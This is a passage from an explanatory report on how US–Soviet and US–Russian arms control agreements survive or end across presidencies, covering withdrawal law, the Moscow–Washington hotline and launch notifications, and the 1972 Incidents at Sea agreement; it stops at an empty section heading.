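# Survival and collapse of US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control across presidencies

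## How arms control agreements bind a president, and how they end

In arms control, rival states promise each other to limit their weapons or the conduct of their armed forces. Since 1963 the United States has made about twenty such agreements, first with the Soviet Union and, after it collapsed in 1991, with Russia. They range from an agreement to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow to treaties under which both sides destroyed whole classes of missiles.

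Some of these agreements have remained in effect under every president since they were signed. Presidents abandoned others after decades, and New START, the last treaty to cap both countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Many of the reasons are political and specific to each agreement. Others are legal, and depend on what kind of commitment a new president inherits and what leaving it requires.

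### Two families and three legal forms

There are two kinds of agreement. A weapon limit caps, bans or removes weapons or weapon tests. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 committed the Soviet Union to destroying about 1,750 missiles and the United States to destroying 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). A communication or conduct agreement sets up a channel, requires notification or sets rules of behaviour, without limiting the number of weapons. One example is the 1963 hotline, which links Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.

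The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It capped no weapons, so by the definition above it belongs with the hotline, but it was a full treaty, and a president later withdrew the United States from it.

Agreements also differ in legal form, which is separate from family. International lawyers use "treaty" for almost any binding agreement between states, but American usage is narrower. The president may ratify an Article II treaty, named after the article of the Constitution that governs it, only after two thirds of the senators present consent. New START took this route. The Senate consents by passing a resolution, often with conditions attached, and the president then ratifies the treaty by signing an instrument of ratification and exchanging it with the other side. An executive agreement, such as the hotline agreement,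 also binds the country under international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds vote. A political commitment is a promise between governments with no legal force, such as the Stockholm Document of 1986, which provided for notice and inspection of military activities in Europe.

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* groups executive agreements by the source of the president's authority: a statute, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements make up the great majority of American international agreements. But Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, drew on databases of more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements and argued that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

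A president cannot freely choose the legal form of an agreement that limits weapons. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids any action that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armaments unless the action rests on the treaty power or on further legislation. Congress passed a joint resolution to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side, and attached a demand that future agreements set equal limits for both countries. Nearly every other weapon limit has gone to the Senate as a treaty, while presidents have set up communication channels and rules of conduct on their own authority. Because the type of agreement and its legal form overlap so heavily, it is hard to separate their effects on whether agreements last.

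### How an agreement ends

Withdrawal is the most visible way these agreements end. International law lets a state leave a binding agreement on the agreement's own terms or with the consent of all parties. A material breach by the other side or a fundamental change of circumstances may also give a right to leave. Arms control treaties usually set terms for withdrawal, and they tend to use one formula. The 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed includes it, and the East German law gazette printed the clause in full in English (*Gesetzblatt der DDR*, Part I, 1972, p. 147). Each party, as a sovereign state, may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its country's supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events in the notice.

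The most important word in the clause is "decides", because it lets the leaving party judge its own case. No court or treaty partner has to agree that the events were extraordinary or the danger real. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, which should, on its face, stop a government from quitting a missile treaty over a trade dispute. "Supreme interests" sets a standard well above cost or inconvenience, but since each party decides for itself whether it has met that standard, the phrase affects how a government must justify leaving more than whether it can leave. The notice period is a stronger constraint. It keeps the treaty binding for some months, during which the other side can bargain, correct a violation or prepare its own forces. The leaving party must also describe the events, which puts its reasons on record for allies and opponents to challenge.

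According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the INF Treaty had an unlimited duration and much the same withdrawal clause, with six months' notice. The North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, requires a year's notice but lets a member leave without having to cite any danger.

A treaty between two parties ends when either one withdraws, but a treaty with more parties can continue among those that remain, as Open Skies did after the United States left in 2020.

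A party that suspends an agreement stops performing some or all of its duties without leaving. In principle it can resume them later, but in the INF case suspension was a step toward withdrawal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed six months later. The treaty remained legally in force during those six months, but neither side was carrying it out.

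An agreement with a fixed term ends when the term runs out unless the parties renew it, so a president can let one end by doing nothing, without giving notice or describing any extraordinary events. New START had a ten-year term. A five-year extension took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have ended, and the treaty expired in 2026. Governments can also keep observing an agreement after its term ends. When the SALT I Interim Agreement reached its five-year limit in 1977, both governments agreed to go on observing it while they negotiated a successor.

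That successor, SALT II, was never ratified. Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979 and sent it to a doubtful Senate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked senators to stop considering it, and they never voted on it. A treaty can also stall in the Foreign Relations Committee, which may not report it to the full Senate. It then stays on the committee's calendar indefinitely. START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, never entered into force even though the Senate approved it in January 1996 and the Russian parliament did so in April 2000.

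When an agreement lapses in practice, it remains legally in force but its meetings, inspections or messages stop. This kind of ending is harder to date because no document marks it. Something similar happened to the political commitment Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin made in June 2021 to open a dialogue on strategic stability. The two governments held rounds of talks in July and September that year, but scheduled no more after Russia invaded Ukraine.

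### Why a president can leave alone

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. Practice has filled that gap, and the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how it has changed. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. During the nineteenth century Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, authorised or instructed the president to give notice of termination, and presidents regularly complied. William McKinley's administration broke with this pattern in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own. Ten years later the State Department's solicitor still considered joint action by president and Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral terminations became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and became the norm over the rest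 of the century.

The Supreme Court has had one case on the question. Carter, who was pursuing closer relations with the People's Republic of China, announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The district court sided with them and held that president and Congress share the power. The court of appeals sided with Carter, but on grounds particular to this treaty, among them that its termination clause set no conditions. (The standard arms control clause does set conditions, so even that ruling would have transferred imperfectly.)

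On 13 December 1979, without hearing argument, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment in *Goldwater v. Carter* and ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint. Six of the nine justices favoured dismissal but did not agree on a reason. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues saw a political question, one that courts must leave to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that reasoning and considered the case premature because Congress as a body had taken no action against Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. He also noted that no constitutional provision explicitly gives the president the power to terminate treaties. Justice Thurgood Marshall concurred without giving reasons. Two other justices wanted a full hearing, and only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter outright.

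No majority of the Supreme Court has ever held that a president may withdraw from a treaty on his own. Still, the courts are unlikely to stop a president who gives notice, and a later suit by members of Congress over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty also failed. Under international law, a head of state's notice takes effect if it follows the treaty's terms, so Moscow doesn't have to wait for Americans to settle the constitutional question. Observers generally accept that a president can end on his own any agreement he can make on his own.

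Defenders of presidential power argue that the president speaks for the nation in foreign affairs and can end a treaty without the Senate, just as he can dismiss officials the Senate has confirmed. Opponents argue that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, the supreme law of the land, and that since a president cannot repeal a statute, ending a treaty made with the Senate's consent should require at least that consent. Thomas Jefferson reasoned this way in 1801, when he wrote that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. Defenders reply that the supremacy clause is meant to put treaties above state law and does not make them statutes in every respect. A *Yale Law Journal* essay, *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, argues that the president has no general power to terminate treaties and that *Goldwater*, a splintered ruling on whether courts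 could hear the case, is no precedent on the merits.

The essay is right about *Goldwater*. On the larger question, most scholars of foreign relations law appear to hold a middle position, that the president may withdraw if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. Congress has seldom forbidden withdrawal, so the second condition has seldom mattered. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring advance notice of a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, responded in 2020 that the president alone has the power to withdraw. This seems to be the first time the executive branch had claimed that the power was exclusive.

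Congress went further in 2023 and barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, quoted in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023), argued in 2019 that a president's authority to withdraw despite such a ban would be "much less certain", and that courts would be more likely to rule on the merits. Nobody has tested this. The NATO statute appears to be the first of its kind, so apparently no arms control treaty had the same protection when a president decided to leave it.

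### Counting survival in handovers

A handover is a change in who holds the US presidency. Re-election does not count, and Donald Trump's two separate arrivals in office count as two. This report counts handovers rather than years because agreements are in danger when a new president takes office. CSBA's *The Next President Can Torch Obama’s Iran Deal*, a commentary from a Washington defence think tank, notes that incoming administrations usually review controversial agreements, and that new presidents have annulled landmark agreements at least three times.

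This count of presidential handovers starts when each agreement was signed and runs to December 2026. The next scheduled handover is in January 2029. John F. Kennedy's government signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and it has since survived 12 handovers, most recently from Biden to Trump. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which sets rules for warships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas, has survived 10 since Richard Nixon's Moscow summit of 1972. The ABM Treaty, from the same summit, survived 6 before it ended, the INF Treaty 5, Open Skies 4 and New START 3.

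These are totals, not rates. New START could not have survived 12 handovers, since only three took place in its lifetime. Counting from signature also inflates the totals for agreements that waited years for ratification. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed under Nixon in 1974, did not enter into force until 1990, four presidents later.

Still, each abandoned treaty had lasted under presidents of both parties, so none was fragile from the start. Five presidents after Nixon, two Democrats and three Republicans, kept the ABM Treaty before George W. Bush left it. Four presidents after Ronald Reagan kept the INF Treaty, and three after George H. W. Bush remained in Open Skies. Their long survival did not guarantee that the treaties would pass the next president's review.

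The table lists nineteen agreements. Most entries follow the Congressional Research Service's April 2022 catalogue. "In force" describes only legal status, which an agreement can keep long after its meetings have stopped.

| Agreement and subject | Signed | President | Legal form | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline: crisis link between the capitals | 1963 | Kennedy | Executive agreement | In force |
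| Limited Test Ban: no tests in the air, in space or under water | 1963 | Kennedy | Article II treaty | In force |
| Accident Measures: steps against accidental nuclear war | 1971 | Nixon | Executive agreement | In force |
| Incidents at Sea: rules for naval encounters | 1972 | Nixon | Executive agreement | In force |
| ABM Treaty: limits on missile defences | 1972 | Nixon | Article II treaty | US withdrew, 2002 |
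| SALT I Interim Agreement: freeze on missile launchers | 1972 | Nixon | Executive agreement, approved by Congress | Term ended 1977; both sides went on observing it |
| Prevention of Nuclear War: restraint in crises | 1973 | Nixon | Executive agreement | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban: 150-kiloton ceiling on underground tests | 1974 | Nixon | Article II treaty | In force since 1990 |
| SALT II: equal ceilings on launchers and bombers | 1979 | Carter | Article II treaty | US never ratified |
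| Stockholm Document: notice and inspection of military activities | 1986 | Reagan | Political commitment | Vienna Document took its place, 1990 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers: message centres for notifications | 1987 | Reagan | Executive agreement | In force |
| INF Treaty: ban on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 1987 | Reagan | Article II treaty | US withdrew, 2019 |
| Launch notifications: 24 hours' notice of missile launches | 1988 | Reagan | Executive agreement | In force |
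| Dangerous Military Activities: rules for peacetime incidents | 1989 | G. H. W. Bush | Executive agreement | In force |
| START I: cuts in long-range nuclear forces | 1991 | G. H. W. Bush | Article II treaty | Expired, 2009 |
| Open Skies: observation flights | 1992 | G. H. W. Bush | Article II treaty | US withdrew, 2020 |
| START II: deeper cuts | January 1993 | G. H. W. Bush | Article II treaty | Never entered into force |
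| Moscow Treaty: 1,700 to 2,200 warheads each | 2002 | G. W. Bush | Article II treaty | New START replaced it, 2011 |
| New START: 1,550 deployed warheads each | 2010 | Obama | Article II treaty | Expired, 2026 |

All three withdrawals in the table are from Article II treaties, the form of agreement that takes the most votes to create. The seven executive agreements on communication and conduct are all still in force, although a president could end any of them with less legal argument than ending the ABM Treaty caused. Legal barriers to leaving therefore don't explain why these agreements have lasted.

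## The hotline and the notification agreements, 1963 to the present

The hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further shipments. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to negotiate a way out through ordinary diplomatic channels. In *Embassy Moscow*, Mullins (2013) describes how staff at the American embassy translated, encoded and dispatched a dozen major messages in a single week.

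On 26 October Khrushchev wrote offering to send no more weapons to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade it. According to the US embassy in Moscow's cable, reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Allowing for the seven-hour time difference, transmission took about eleven and a half hours. By the next morning a second, more demanding letter had arrived, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two reflected Moscow's position.

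Radio was faster, so both leaders began to use it. Kennedy opens his answer of 28 October, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), by explaining that he is replying to a broadcast because the official text has not reached him. The White House made the answer public at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time on the State Department's cable to Moscow. But anyone could listen to a broadcast, and Kennedy wanted to keep one part of the settlement secret, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, so he sent his brother Robert to discuss it with the Soviet ambassador in person.

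*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) traces the idea of a direct link back to 1958, when it made no progress. The United States proposed it again at the Geneva disarmament talks two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, which surprised US officials. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

The text is very short. *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), commits each government to run the link on its own territory, keep it working and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The link is for "use in time of emergency", but neither leader has to send a message or answer one. The memorandum sets no end date, so no president has had to renew it.

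### How the link worked

The hotline carried text between teletype machines, which print what an operator types at the other end, and was never a red telephone. Its main cable circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit through Tangier served as backup.

Each side wrote its messages in its own language, and the receiving side relied on its own translators to read them. To give each capital machines with the other's alphabet, the two governments swapped four sets of teletype equipment without payment.

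The two countries encrypted hotline messages with tapes of random characters. A machine combined each character of the message with one from the tape, and a machine at the other end reversed the process with an identical tape. Operators used each pair of tapes only once. The tapes could not be sent over the line itself, so couriers delivered them through the embassies. The method also had a diplomatic advantage, since it needed no secret mathematics and neither country had to show the other how it protected its own communications.

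Operators tested the link every hour. The Americans sent test messages in the even hours and the Soviets in the odd ones. The messages were often passages from authors such as Shakespeare and Chekhov. The tests helped reveal breaks in the cable, which crossed several countries and was often damaged by accident. A bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

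### Upgrades under later presidents

The hotline had domestic critics at first. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that Kennedy had opened a hot line to an enemy before opening one to a friend. Yet all three major upgrades that Miller lists came under Republican presidents.

Nixon's government agreed in September 1971 to add satellite circuits to the hotline, which did not depend on a cable across northern Europe. The agreement's annex, published by FAS as *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, kept the old circuits running until the responsible agencies on both sides agreed to close them. By the time the satellite link became operational in January 1978, under Carter, the presidency had changed hands twice.

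In July 1984, when relations with Moscow were poor, the Reagan administration agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. These were faster than teletype and let leaders send maps, charts and drawings, according to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984). The machines were in place by 1986. Under George W. Bush, the two countries built a dedicated computer network for email, which began operating on 1 January 2008.

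Democratic presidents added lines alongside the original. In 1999 Bill Clinton's administration agreed to link the vice president with the Russian prime minister, and the national security adviser with his Russian counterpart. Barack Obama's administration added a line for cyber incidents in 2013.

### Two wars on the hotline

The hotline's first real test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States backed Israel, and the Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria. At 7:57 a.m. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telephoned President Lyndon Johnson to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted him on the hotline, according to the Johnson Library's note on Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). The State Department's *217. Editorial Note* records that the message arrived at 7:59 and describes it as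 the first substantive one since the link opened. Kosygin wanted an immediate end to the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel.

Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. According to the source note to Johnson's *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), American operators sent it at 8:57 and Soviet operators received it at 8:59. Transmission took two minutes, so nearly all of the hour between the two messages was spent on translation, discussion and drafting, which no machine could have shortened by much.

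The two leaders exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June. Kosygin complained repeatedly that Johnson's assurances did not match what Israel was doing. On the last morning he threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned that events "may bring us into a clash". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that at this point the hotline intensified the crisis. Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, which probably did as much to end the danger as the leaders' messages. Miller also draws on a study by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages were moving faster than the diplomats' reports.

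Nixon used the hotline to pressure Moscow in December 1971, during the war between India, which had Soviet support, and Pakistan, which had American support. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". The message urged haste to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Carter later said that the message he sent over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest of his presidency.

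### From accidents to missile launches

The hotline memorandum let the leaders decide when to send a message. The 1971 accident measures agreement, signed on the same day as the satellite upgrade agreement, made some messages mandatory. Each side must tell the other at once about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of war. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory towards the other side. Urgent messages under the agreement go mainly over the hotline.

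That left two gaps. A country could still test a long-range missile without notice if the missile stayed within its own territory or flew away from the other side. The hotline, a channel for heads of government, was also poorly suited to routine messages, and during Carter's presidency the Soviets asked Washington to stop using it for them.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, dealt with the second problem. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace some of the impetus to Congress. After a series of crises in 1983, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, sponsored a resolution expressing concern about the growing number of ways a nuclear war could start. William Ury, a negotiation scholar, proposed a joint crisis centre in 1985. The governments created a more modest system, with a national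 office in each capital, a permanent link between the two, and staff on duty around the clock.

The American centre is in the State Department and has had a line to the Russian armed forces since 1988, according to TIME. It has received thousands of notifications over that line. In 2021 the department renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The centres pass on the notices that other agreements require but do not negotiate. A new agreement can use them without setting up its own channel.

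The 1988 launch notification agreement closed the first gap. It covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whichever way the missile flies. For example, at least 24 hours before Russia tests a submarine missile, the Russian centre sends the American centre the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. When American satellites detect the launch, officers can compare it with the notice. If the time and place match, they have good reason to treat it as a test. The United States gives Russia the same notice of its own launches.

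The country that sends a launch notice gets much of the benefit, because it does not want its rival to mistake the missile for an attack. The 1987 and 1988 agreements have lasted through seven changes of US president, and the accident measures agreement through ten.

### What still works in 2026

In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and Russia stopped the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that month that she expected only the launch notifications under the 1988 agreement to continue, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed that Russia would "continue to implement the 1988 agreement", Yeni Safak reported. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) noted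 that he would not say whether the agreement covered every missile test that Russia had to announce under New START.

The United States made the same exception. In June 2023 it stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were, in retaliation for the suspension, but said it would keep announcing launches of intercontinental and submarine missiles, according to Al Jazeera's *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal*.

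The 1988 agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it, so the legal duty to give notice remains. But neither government appears to have confirmed publicly since New START expired that the notices still go out. After the expiry, TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted a commentator named Korotchenko, who argued that it "remains essential" to keep at least the exchange of launch notices. He was not speaking for the government, and he described the notices as a practice under New START, without mentioning the older agreement. The official statements of 2023 are therefore the last firm evidence that the notices continued.

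Putin and Trump apparently talk by means other than the hotline. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 22 October 2026 that they constantly assure each other that they are ready to speak at any moment, according to Российская газета's *Песков* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper. Their last conversation, on 9 October, was a telephone call about Ukraine, Iran and trade. Peskov did not mention the hotline, which is a written link. In November 2024, while Biden was still president, Peskov had said that the two presidents had a special secure line and answered "no" when a reporter asked whether it was in use. He probably meant that no messages were passing between the leaders, which has been true for most of the hotline's history. The public record does not show when either leader last sent a substantive message over it.

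### Why these agreements have lasted

The obvious explanation is that the agreements cost little and that each side benefits from being understood by the other. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist quoted by Miller, called the price of even an improved hotline "virtually insignificant". Since the agreements limit no weapons, no general or senator can complain that they weaken the country's forces.

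The best evidence for the second half of the explanation comes from 2023, when the United States and Russia, though hostile to each other, reviewed the information they exchanged and decided what to withhold. Both withheld details of where their forces were but kept sending launch notices, which stop a test from looking like an attack. This isn't conclusive, because the notices also had a legal basis outside New START, so Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting them. But either government could have stopped sending them, and both said they would continue.

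"Understanding" needs a broad definition for the hotline, because Kosygin in 1967 and Nixon in 1971 wanted the other side to understand a threat. Taylor and Bean's *Close Calls* found that institutions describe hotlines with several competing ideas of what "communication" means. That vagueness may have helped the hotline survive, since a president can use it either to reassure Moscow or to frighten it.

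Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, because equally cheap hotlines elsewhere have done worse. Miller notes that observers have called the India–Pakistan hotline moribund, that the line between North and South Korea goes quiet in periods of tension, and that India and China agreed on a hotline in 2010 but had not put it into operation a decade later. The Washington–Moscow link had permanent crews who tested it hourly, so it was maintained even when the leaders had nothing to say. The size of the two arsenals must also matter, though it's hard to tell how much.

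The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War required even less of the two governments than the hotline. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war, not to threaten or use force against each other or each other's allies, and to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict arose. Four months later, during another war between Israel and its neighbours, Brezhnev warned that he might send Soviet troops to the region on his own. Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world before answering him. Nixon's reply did cite the agreement, warning that Brezhnev would violate it if he acted alone.

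The agreement is still in force after ten presidential handovers. It created no office, requires no regular messages, and lets each government decide when a situation is dangerous enough to require consultation. Presidents have had little reason to leave it, and it would be hard to tell if one had stopped observing it.

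## The Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 to the present

Whereas the hotline lets leaders talk once a crisis has begun, the Incidents at Sea agreement deals with collisions and misread manoeuvres between American and Soviet forces, far from either capital, that could start one.

Air clashes between 1945 and 1960 had already killed more than one hundred American and Soviet aviators, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). In the 1960s the confrontations spread to ships, as the Soviet Union built up its navy, the Vietnam War drew American warships to Asia, and the two fleets kept meeting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aircraft flew close past one another, ships bumped, and each side made threatening movements.

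Some of this harassment had a military use. An aircraft carrier has to hold a steady course while planes take off and land, so a destroyer that cuts across its path can interrupt flying without firing a shot. But a captain might misjudge the distance, or mistake a feigned attack for a real one.

After a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan, the United States proposed talks in March or April 1968 (accounts differ on the month). The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) gives three reasons for the eventual agreement: both countries feared that an incident could escalate, their relations were improving, and their surveillance of each other was becoming more alike. The third reason matters most for what followed, because a navy that both conducts surveillance and is subject to it has something to gain from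 rules on surveillance.

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American side and returned with a provisional text that met all the major US objectives, partly because the Soviets agreed to postpone issues he had no authority to discuss, chiefly encounters between aircraft. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memo to Henry Kissinger from a member of his staff, relayed Warner's warning that the Soviets would expect some American concession on aircraft before giving final approval. Sonnenfeldt favoured going ahead, but first wanted a study to ensure that the American position would protect "operational and intelligence interests".

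The two navies also disagreed about distances and never settled the question. The Soviets wanted the agreement to specify how close a ship or aircraft could come. The Americans wanted general rules of conduct, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the issue, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, an essay by a Naval War College historian.

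After a second round of talks in Washington, Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It took effect the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. The executive agreement attracted far less attention at Nixon's summit than the new limits on missiles and missile defences.

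### The rules at sea

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, explains that the agreement fills gaps in international rules. The existing collision regulations for ships did not fully account for one ship spying on another, and no recognised international rules covered encounters between military aircraft, or between aircraft and ships.

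The agreement first requires both navies to obey the rules of the road. Ships must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision", as quoted in Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016). They must not hinder the other side's formations by manoeuvring, a rule that protects carriers while they are flying aircraft. They must also avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes where international traffic schemes apply.

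The agreement still allows surveillance, which neither navy would have agreed to ban. A ship following the other side's fleet must stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it is watching, but its captain judges the exact distance.

Ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft. They also may not launch objects towards those ships and aircraft or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge, where the glare could blind the crew. The Navy's 2008 list of banned acts also includes harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications. Pilots must use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of planned actions that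 could endanger shipping or aircraft.

The agreement mostly excludes submarines. Ships must signal when submarines are exercising nearby, but the rules apply to submarines only on the surface, so they don't cover one submerged submarine trailing another.

In 1974 the two navies also adopted a special code that lets captains tell each other what they are about to do. It supplements the international signals that all ships use. An American captain can announce a manoeuvre by flags, flashing light or radio, addressing the other ship as "Russian warship" when he uses the radio. He first sends a signal meaning that the next group comes from the shared code, then the group for the manoeuvre. Neither crew has to speak the other's language, although the US Navy also allows plain English by radio when safety requires it.

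In May 1973, at their first review meeting, the navies negotiated a protocol that extended some of the agreement's protections to civilian ships. Each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's merchant and other non-military vessels. The governments amended the agreement again in 1998 through an exchange of diplomatic notes. Its title now refers to waters outside the territorial sea, the belt of water next to a country's coast, instead of to the high seas.

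### How a complaint reaches the annual review

The agreement requires the two sides to meet every year. The navies take turns as host, and admirals lead the delegations. At the first review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American delegation, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, first deputy chief of the Soviet navy's main staff, led the Soviet one. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, recounts that Weinel ordered his team to avoid posturing, show no interest in secrets, and admit to themselves "that the Russians could be right".

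When Alekseyev and Weinel first met, the airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, and Weinel told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

A complaint begins with a report from the ship involved. If a Russian frigate aims its guns at an American destroyer, for example, the destroyer promptly sends a message with the ships' positions, courses and speeds and any signals they exchanged. Navy headquarters can use that message to raise the matter quickly with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days, and the fleet commander adds an evaluation. If the navies do not settle the matter sooner, the report becomes evidence at the next annual review.

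In its guidance, the Navy considers narrated video by far the most convincing evidence of a violation, preferably with part of the American ship in the foreground to show distance. Close-up photographs taken for intelligence are of limited value because they leave out the surroundings. To prove that a ship aimed its guns, the crew needs video or a series of pictures showing the weapons move. When Russia alleges an American violation, the American units involved must follow the same reporting procedure.

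The Navy tells its officers not to describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests, which the United States makes separately. An admiral can therefore admit a mistake or promise a change without his government having to concede anything in public.

Many participants credit this arrangement for the agreement's long life. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed of the original talks, two sessions of nine days each, to practical discussion between naval staffs away from political attention. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, believed that the Soviet navy also wanted to protect the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Most of this testimony comes from American officers, who had a professional stake in the meetings too. Still, the Soviet navy's conduct in the early 1980s supports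 Melanson's view.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Accounts of the agreement report that incidents fell. Winkler found that they "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, and Air University's review of his book describes a dramatic decline in both their number and severity. In 1985 John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

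The numbers behind these judgements are harder to use. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That is roughly seven a year up to 2016, where the book ends, but the total includes encounters with the Chinese navy and comes without a comparable figure for the 1960s. The agreement also gave captains a reason and a procedure to report incidents, so the later records may be more complete than the earlier ones. If so, incidents fell by more than a simple comparison would suggest.

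Even good figures could not show that the agreement caused the whole decline. Relations were improving when the navies signed it, and the United States soon left Vietnam, which removed one reason the fleets had been meeting. By 1980 the Soviet navy was also keeping its missile submarines in protected waters near home. Better evidence comes from cases where one side complained and the other changed its behaviour.

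Lehman gave examples of this in 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to the way American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures, which suggests that the reviews could restrain both sides. Lehman's praise is more persuasive than a negotiator's would be because he was a hawkish official in an administration with little enthusiasm for agreements with Moscow.

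### Afghanistan and the Korean airliner

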